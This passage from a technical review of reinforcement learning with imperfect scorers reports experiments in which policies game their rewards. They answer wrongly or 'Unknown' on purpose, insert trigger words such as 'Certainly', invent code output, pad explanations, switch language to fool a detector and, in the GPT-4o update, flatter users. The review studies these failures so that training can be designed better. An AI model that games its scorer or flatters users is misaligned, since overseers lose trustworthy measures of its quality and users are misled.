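| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier penalty as the only reward, accuracy was 0.03% or lower on every test set in the study. The logarithmic score, another standard way of rating probabilities, had the same effect when used alone. With the RLCR reward, the model was about as accurate as with the plain correctness reward.

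Doubling the Brier penalty changes the average reward of an honest policy from $p^2$ to $p(2p-1)$. This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the policy would earn more by giving up on such questions. On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Tan and colleagues read this as a sign that the policy chose which questions to get wrong. When the rewards allowed this exploitation, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 in the last step of training.

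Developers can detect the flaw before training by checking that, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one. The RLCR reward passes because both earn 0. Doubling the penalty makes it fail, since a right answer then earns −1 and a wrong one 0. With a logarithmic score, a right answer at zero confidence incurs an infinite loss, which no correctness bonus can offset unless the developer limits how close to 0 the confidence may go. Tan and colleagues prove that if a reward passes this test and already makes honest confidence the best choice, the policy can never gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

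A policy does not always learn the behavior its reward favors. Under the double penalty, the model would have gained by giving up on the hardest questions of BigMath, another mathematics set, because it fails on most of them. Yet its accuracy on these questions was 31.9%, almost the same as the 32.3% for correctness alone. Conversely, one reward that passes the test lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath questions to 33.1%. The study does not establish exactly when exploitation occurs.

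The main benefit of RLCR is that the model's stated confidence better matches its accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their own version of HotpotQA with missing texts. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. After training for correctness alone, the error was 0.37 and accuracy was 63.0%. After RLCR, the error was 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%. In mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The reward mattered much more than the prompt. When the researchers asked the model trained for correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

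The untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40 on six datasets that were not part of the HotpotQA training. Training for correctness alone raised the error to 0.46, while training with RLCR instead lowered it to 0.21. An error of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes assigned several contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. A policy that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. In mathematics, a right answer from the RLCR model had a higher confidence than a wrong one in 67% of random pairs. A separate classifier, trained on labelled answers from the conventional model, reached 78%, but it requires training and running a second large model. On HotpotQA,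 RLCR was slightly ahead, with 69% against 66%.

The method has also spread to long factual texts, where *LoVeC* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve stated confidence. The improvement carried over to short answers. Work on agents is less advanced. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier confidence rewards calibrate a model's confidence in a single output, not in an agent's chance of completing a long task.

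### When a judge supplies the correctness label

The RLCR experiments used known answers to label responses as correct or incorrect. When there is no answer key, a judge can supply the label $c$. The mathematics stays the same, but $p$ becomes the probability that the judge accepts the answer. The policy learns to choose the answer the judge is most likely to accept and to predict the probability of acceptance.

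Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever their subject or style. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% chance of acceptance, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.66. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has a 36% chance of acceptance, so the policy would state 0.36, more than three times the true probability. Its confidence would look perfectly calibrated in any test that used the same judge.

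If the judge's two acceptance rates were known and constant, a developer could convert the stated confidence back into a probability of being right, in this example by subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.6. But estimating the rates requires some answers of known correctness, and the rates may differ between types of question.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, made prediction of the judge an explicit goal. Their policy answers open-ended requests and then predicts the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 will give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its reward is

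$$R = 0.7\,Q + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{e}{9}\right)^2$$

where $Q$ is the judge's average score for the first three qualities, divided by 9, and $e$ is the average error of the five predictions. Between phases of reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained the policy directly on the judge's actual scores. They restricted this step to the tokens that state the predictions, so that it would not alter the answers.

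A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the judge's scores fairly well before any such training. Its squared term averaged 0.63, equivalent to an error of about 1.8 points on every quality. Training on 160 prompts raised the average to 0.73, or an error of about 1.3 points. The judge's scores for the answers themselves also rose, from 0.64 to 0.70 on the same test set.

The predictions also became more accurate for judges not used in training. The average rose from 0.59 to 0.67 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and from 0.65 to 0.71 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a general notion of quality, not merely GPT-5.4's preferences. The same result would also be expected if the three judges share some biases, and the researchers acknowledge that their measurements may inherit such biases because every evaluator was a language model. A predicted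 score of 9 for correctness therefore means that a judge will probably consider the answer correct.

This reward also protects answer quality less than the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. If the judge scores an answer 7 out of 9 on each of the three qualities that count, and the policy's predictions of those scores are off by 3 points on average, the reward is 0.54 + 0.13 = 0.68. A weaker answer with scores of 5 and perfect predictions gets 0.39 + 0.30 = 0.69. The policy can therefore get a higher reward by writing a worse answer whose scores are easier to predict. There was no sign of this in the experiments, where answer quality held steady or improved on all the benchmarks.

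### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Some second rewards favour answers that would get a low score on a good measure of accuracy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

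OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response. One update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

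An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen in a weighted sum. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and a flattering one 0.5. On user approval, the candid answer scores 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.3, the candid answer's lead shrinks from 0.30 to 0.12, and training still favours it. Adding another signal with the same weight and bias would turn that lead into a deficit of 0.06. Testing either signal alone would therefore not reveal the problem. OpenAI has not published its weights, but the pattern fits its report that each change had looked beneficial individually.

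OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and a policy that had learned to collect approval would do well on those ratings for the same reason it did well in training. OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable test results.

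OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Its account does not describe a training run that left out only the feedback reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

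## Random and systematic errors in the scorer

Every scorer makes mistakes, and their effect on training depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Errors are random if the scorer is equally likely to misjudge any right answer and equally likely to misjudge any wrong one, though the two rates may differ. Errors are systematic if their likelihood also depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as its format, its length or a particular word.

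In the ice example, a scorer that randomly rejects one right answer in ten is as likely to reject answer A as answer C. A scorer that rejects everything shorter than a full sentence always rejects C, the fragment "less dense than water", but the policy can avoid this error by writing full sentences. A scorer that accepts every answer containing the word "molecules" is more dangerous, because the policy can get rewarded for wrong answers that include the word.

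### How much signal random errors leave

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how random errors affect GRPO when the scorer outputs 0 or 1. Let $t$ be the true positive rate, $f$ the false positive rate, and $p$ the share of the policy's current answers to a question that are wrong.

1. A right answer gets an average reward of $t$, and a wrong one gets $f$.
2. The average over all answers is $(1-p)\,t + p f$, which equals $t - p\,(t-f)$.
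3. Subtracting this average leaves right answers with an expected advantage of $p\,(t-f)$ and wrong answers with $-(1-p)(t-f)$.
4. The gap between the two is

$$J = t - f$$

This quantity is Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.6. If half the policy's answers are wrong, right answers get an advantage of +0.3 on average and wrong ones −0.3, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 from a perfect scorer. For graded scores, the gap is the average score of right answers minus that of wrong ones.

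If $J$ is positive, training makes right answers more likely. If $J$ is zero, the scorer accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the policy changes only by chance. If $J$ is negative, the scorer accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse. A scorer can be correct most of the time without having a positive $J$. For example, when 90% of answers are wrong, a scorer that rejects every answer is correct 90% of the time, but its $J$ is 0.

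With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the gap becomes $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad and colleagues then derive how fast the share of wrong answers changes:

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Here $s$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Learning is slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and it never starts if the policy has no chance of producing a right answer.

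The acceptance rates that Tao and colleagues measured for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM give a $J$ of 0.453, 0.507, 0.499 and 0.443 at thresholds of 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the choice of threshold matters little by this measure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on other data in which the same model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, for a higher $J$ of 0.588. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to recognise than a policy's own mistakes.

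### When noise changes only the speed

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. They randomly reversed unit test results at controlled rates and ran each setting five times.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
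| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of learning in every row, but its size did not fully determine the results, since the two settings with a $J$ of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart. The standard deviation $\sigma$ may explain the difference. When only 12.8% of programs are right, a strict scorer that accepts 30% of those and no wrong ones gives few rewards, so $\sigma$ is only 0.19 and $J/\sigma$ is 1.56. The lenient scorer, which accepts every right program and 70% of wrong ones, gives a $\sigma$ of 0.44 and a ratio of 0.68. The experiment used groups of eight, in which the strict scorer often rewards nothing at all. Allowing for that, and assuming equally hard questions, the gaps in average normalized advantage between right and wrong programs are about 0.75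 for the strict scorer and 0.60 for the lenient one. The order would reverse for a policy that was right most of the time.

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $J$ is positive, noise slows learning but does not change where it ends. At a $J$ of 0.5, they estimate, training needs about twice as many steps. The conclusion rests on several conditions:

- The errors are random.
- $J$ stays above zero on each question throughout training. A positive average can hide questions on which it is negative.
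- The policy sometimes gives a right answer.
- The updates are small, and training continues for long enough.
- There is no KL penalty.

The last condition fails in many training runs. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the starting model. A smaller $J$ weakens the push, so the policy settles closer to the starting model, and further training does not close the gap. The experiment had no KL penalty, but it stopped after 1,410 steps, when every noisy run was still below the clean one, so it could not show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

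Other experiments with random errors gave mixed results. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with the rewards reversed on 30%. The theory predicts only slower learning at that 30% rate, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.4.

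$J$ does not necessarily stay constant either. The survey describes a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. With a 17% rejection rate, $J$ is positive only if the verifier accepts more than 83% of right answers. On the hardest quarter of the problems, it accepted 51% of right answers. The 17% and 51% figures may not describe the same answers, but if they did, $J$ would be negative on the hardest problems, where the policy has the most to learn.

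### Training with noisy tests and imperfect judges

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several kinds of error on short Python problems. The reward for a program was the share of its three unit tests that it passed. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 problems and evaluated it on 90 others with the unaltered tests. In four settings they reversed 10% of the test results. In two more, a judge model predicted the results by reading the program and the tests, without running them.

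| Training signal | Runs | Best score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Tests without errors | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 10% noise, all results for a question reversed together | 6 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| 10% noise, one test reversed for all answers | 2 | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| 10% noise, all results for one answer reversed | 2 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| 10% noise, each result reversed separately | 2 | 0.854 | 0.852 |
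| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 |

All four noise settings have the same error rates, and therefore the same $J$ of 0.8, but their best scores differ by up to four points. Reversing the results of a whole group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $e$, the average advantage is $(1-e) - e = 1-2e$ times the original, so at 10% noise the average update has the same direction and 80% of its original strength. Reversing the results of a single answer changes its rank within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation then changes the other answers' advantages too. This could plausibly explain the difference in scores, but two runs per setting are too few to establish it.

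Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate at which they reversed whole groups. The best score was 0.896 at 20% noise, 0.880 at 30% and 0.817 at 40%. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference from clean training runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.2. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, the best score was still 0.599, well above the untrained model's. This is probably because the noise did not affect a separate penalty of 0.25 for answers without a code block, so the model could keep learning to format its answers even when the test results carried no information about correctness.

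The larger judge preserved about 93% of the improvement over the untrained model and the smaller one about half, so only the larger one was "good enough". With the 4-billion-parameter judge, performance peaked early and then fell while the judge's own rewards kept rising. Both judges identified more than 90% of the passed tests, but the smaller one's predicted passes were wrong more often. Each judge had only one training run and rated only its own policy's answers, so the comparison can't show which property made the difference. The best scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected them on the same 90 problems they used to report the results.

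The policy cannot exploit random reversals of the scorer's verdicts if they are drawn anew each time a question comes up. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots in a verifier.

### Errors that the policy can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) built such blind spots into an exact checker. The policies learned to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One altered checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word, another accepted near misses, and a third rejected right answers that used a common formatting mark. The table shows the share of new test questions that each policy answered correctly after training.

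| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
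| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected half its right answers at random. Rejecting a format also mostly delayed learning, because the policies stopped using that format. Wrongly accepting answers with a recognisable feature did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the policy soon learned to produce them, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer. Right and wrong answers then earned the same reward, so $J$ was close to zero and accuracy levelled off. When errors are systematic, the policy can lower $J$ by changing how it answers, so $J$ is not a fixed property of the scorer.

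The two trigger words had different effects because each was associated with a different way of answering. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened its answers with the word and then mostly calculated correctly. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave about −33.05.

Egashira and colleagues capture this difference in a quantity they call the conditional advantage of a trigger:

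$$C(k) = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{y \in S_k} A^*(y)$$

$S_k$ is the set of sampled answers that contain trigger $k$, and $A^*$ is the advantage each would get from an exact checker. In the ice example, without division by the standard deviation, a trigger that appears only in the correct answers A and C has a conditional advantage of +0.5. A trigger that appears only in the incorrect answers B and D has −0.5, and one that appears in A and B has 0. The conditional advantage shows whether answers with the trigger already tend to be correct before the scorer starts rewarding the trigger.

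The researchers then trained OLMo separately with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding "to the result" reinforced a phrase from ordinary correct solutions, so accuracy levelled off. Rewarding "reason step by", which comes from the instructions, taught the policy to repeat its prompt without answering. The phrase "let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the policy stopped using it before it could do harm. A trigger with a positive conditional advantage can spread even if it is rare at first, because the policy learns it along with correct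 solutions.

The first two phrases were almost equally common at the start, so the initial error rate could not have predicted which run would collapse. It was also a poor predictor in two further experiments. In one, the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing only errors above the right answer, or only errors below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate. In the other, the checker rejected all right answers written in English. Its initial false negative rate was close to 1, but the policies recovered. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the program used to detect the language.

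Replacing the faulty checker with an exact one at every tenth step was enough to raise accuracy in the runs that would otherwise have levelled off. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required an exact check at every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct calculation.

The pattern was the same in three repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model. However, Egashira and colleagues planted the triggers themselves, whereas a developer using a learned scorer doesn't know its triggers in advance. The developer would also need known answers to compute the conditional advantage.

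Naturally occurring errors can be less harmful, even when they are persistent. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a standard set of Python problems whose unit tests accept some wrong programs every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with these tests, about three per problem, and five times with a different suite of about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the two groups of models ended only 0.2 points apart on new problems. The upper bound on the loss from using the original tests was 0.75 points.

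Zhang audited every falsely rewarded program from the first model and found that about 48% of the rewards had gone to wrong code. Most of the others reflected faults or debatable requirements in the longer test suite. But the share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of faulty programs. The policy may have had little to learn from the errors because a weak test rewards a mistake specific to one problem, whereas "Certainly" earns a reward on every question. The runs used small models and lasted only 400 steps, so a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might still find errors to exploit.

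### A task with a computable true reward

Measuring how a faulty scorer affects the quality of explanations requires a task where that quality can be computed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses access rules, which decide whether to allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check all of them to determine exactly which features are responsible for a decision. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, states the decision and explains it by citing features.

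The true reward combines precision $P$ (the share of cited features that matter) with recall $R$ (how completely the explanation covers a sufficient reason). Its main term is $2PR/(P+R)$, with deductions for a wrong decision or excessive length. Late in training with a faulty scorer, one explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8, which gives a score of 0.55.

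The faulty scorer in that run checked only whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. An answer citing eight features, including the right three, always passed this check, so the scorer did not penalize padding. On requests under rules not used in training, the scorer's measure of quality was 0.940 after 150 steps, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward instead raised true quality to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

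Before training, the researchers audited the scorers on specially written explanations, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones. The main result of the audit is the selection error, the probability that a scorer prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The table compares this error with the outcome of training. Two values mean that the researchers ran the setting twice.

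| Scorer | Selection error | True quality after training | Steps without signal, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Each feature misread with 5% chance | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Each feature misread with 15% chance | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
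| Each feature misread with 30% chance | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Some features treated as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Judge model | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

The scorer that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage than several others. The policy already made the right decision almost every time, so all the answers in a group usually got full marks, and in 137 of the 150 steps the policy had nothing to learn from. The check was accurate about decisions but did not assess the explanations, the part the researchers wanted to improve.

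Noise did more harm here than in the coding experiments. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features is not comparable with 15% noise in the verdict on a whole answer, because it leaves only about 20% of explanations (0.85^10) without any error. True quality ended below its starting level, which should not happen if noise only slows learning. An earlier run without a limit on the size of updates fell to 0.083, so the training method also affects how much noise a policy can tolerate.

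The researchers had expected the judge model to do harm, because it initially rated explanations at 0.884 when their true quality was 0.731. But it mostly ranked them correctly, and the policy trained with it ended up performing as well as the exact-reward runs. The selection error in the table comes from a separate audit on the training rules. The judge only identified the features that an explanation cited, and a program with access to the rules calculated the reward. The result also comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about a judge that has to determine the truth itself.

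### Predicting the damage and repeating the runs

A scorer's errors reach the policy only in steps where the answers in a group get different scores. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiplied the selection error $s$ by the share $u$ of such steps, which a short trial run can estimate. The loss of quality compared with exact-reward training was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u$$

with a $\beta$ of 1.81 for scorers that overrate answers on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With a selection error of 0.2 and differing scores in 60% of the steps, the predicted loss is 0.22 for an overrating scorer and 0.09 for an underrating one.

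The researchers advise developers to prefer a scorer that is too strict over one that is too lenient, but the difference between the two depends on the weighting by $u$. Without that weighting, two scorers in the table look much alike. The recall-only scorer had a selection error of 0.132 and lowered true quality by 0.18. The scorer that misread features with 15% probability had a selection error of 0.143 and lowered true quality by 0.19 in one run and 0.22 in the other. The recall-only scorer, which is the lenient one, caused its drop in half as many effective steps.

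Experiments on 0-or-1 verdicts are also inconclusive. False positives did more harm than false negatives in the runs by Rad and colleagues. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that found the opposite on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The ratio $J/\sigma$ would be higher for the lenient scorer there if the policy already solved most of the problems.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula to 13 completed runs. They then repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, a second model and several training settings. The sufficiency scorer did damage in all ten new runs that used it, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. Padding appeared again, and the scorer that checked only decisions again gave no signal in most steps. In one run with that scorer, true quality still ended 0.094 below the exact-reward run, although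 its scores were near perfect.

The size of the loss did not replicate. The sufficiency scorer caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Tests of numerical precision, the number of trained parameters and the amount of training did not explain the gap. The fitted values of $\beta$ also fell, to 0.565 and 0.175. Overrating was again worse than underrating, but the 95% interval for the ratio between the two ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The audit is therefore more useful for choosing between scorers than for predicting the size of a loss.

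The researchers also tested the models on 14 real access policies. The model that had learned to pad had the highest combined score there, 0.779, because it cited almost every feature and many of them mattered. Its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest. Anyone choosing a model by the combined score alone would have picked the damaged one.

### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some departures from the true reward make no difference and a few speed up learning, whereas the experiments so far count every departure as a loss. They start with a simplified model of how training changes an answer's probability. Each answer has its own adjustable number, which grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The number can therefore grow faster for a common answer of middling quality than for a rare excellent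 one.

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the advantages of the two good answers are 1.62 and 1.42. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives growth rates of 0.016 and 0.284, so the mediocre answer's probability grows more than 17 times as fast. Once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the best answer, by now even rarer, has an advantage of only about 0.2.

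If a scorer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy no longer gets stuck on that answer and moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If a bad answer scores below the policy's average, its exact score makes little difference, because training suppresses it anyway. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes are also mostly harmless.

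The same mechanism can also make the policy stall on a common bad answer that the scorer mistakenly gives a middling score, even if that answer doesn't outscore the best one.

The researchers tested the idea on requests with two instructions, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. If one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. If the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, however, the policy learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

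This benefit hardly applies to a scorer meant to separate right answers from wrong ones, because no answer is mediocre when the true reward is 0 or 1. It matters for research plans or health advice, where answers can be partly good. To use it deliberately, a developer would need to know which answers are mediocre and whether the policy can find better ones. The proofs also assume a single question, a simplified policy and exact gradients.

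Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust the usual accuracy measure for reward models. Their version doesn't penalize a wrongly ordered pair if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

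## How training exploits a learned scorer

A test measures a scorer on a fixed sample of answers. In training, the policy supplies the answers, and each update moves it towards the ones that scored well, so a scoring error that is rare in a test can become common. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has no content but always gets full marks. This adds 0.01 percentage points to the scorer's error rate in a test, which is too little to notice. If each round of training raises the odds of such an answer by 5%, then after 190 rounds about half of the policy's answers will be empty, and at least half of the unchanged scorer's scores will be wrong.

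Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while damaging it. Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which the scorer's rating keeps rising while true quality falls. A scorer's mistakes alone don't cause either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the true reward and the scorer's rating the proxy gap. It defines hacking as beginning when training systematically shifts probability towards answers that score higher but are worse.

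A policy can earn a lot of false credit early in training, before any decline in quality shows. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a reference panel to check the rubric criteria that a weak judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the panel rejected about 39% of these judgments at first, and that share rose by about 25 points by the end of training. Quality peaked at step 200 with the weak judge but was still improving at the last checkpoint with a strong judge.

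### The law of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of how training exploits a reward model. They trained policies against reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This model labelled the answer pairs used to train the smaller reward models, and they treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth.

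For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting model and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the loss that builds up with distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain is 1 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.72$, is down to 0.98 at $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 7.39$. Any further training leaves the policy worse than it started.

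Whatever the coefficients, the gain falls to zero at 2.72 times the distance at which it peaks. In runs without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. The formula fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, and it applies only to reinforcement learning. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the scorer picks one of $n$ answers from an untrained policy, the law is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, without the logarithm.

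Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so they delayed the decline more than they sped up the early gain. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made little difference to the peak, which came at nearly the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues explain the curve with two mechanisms. If a rating is the true reward plus independent noise, then picking highly rated answers partly means picking answers whose noise happens to be high. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward rises only half as much as the rating. But it still rises, so this mechanism can't produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, length may correlate with quality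 throughout the training sample, so the scorer keeps rewarding it far beyond the point where it helps.

These experiments used another reward model as the ground truth, so the law describes how far a small model's ratings diverge from those of the larger model it imitates. It does not cover the mistakes people make when they compare answers, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the law to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality. The same formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, which makes the law's exact form less certain.

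Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Divergence beyond about $\log M$ therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Gains also grow very slowly with data, since raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. With a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the gold reward, the rule fitted the peak gains closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest scorer. These results come from selecting and reweighting a fixed model's answers, and nobody has yet tested the rule by training a policy.

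### Verifiers that accepted meaningless text

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed reward hacking in mathematics, where they could measure the harm it did. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and no KL penalty. A rule first compared each answer with the known solution. If the rule rejected the answer, a language model acting as verifier compared the two again and could overturn the rejection. The second check was meant to catch correct answers in unusual formats, since the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. Because the verifier saw only rejected answers, it could do harm only by accepting wrong ones.

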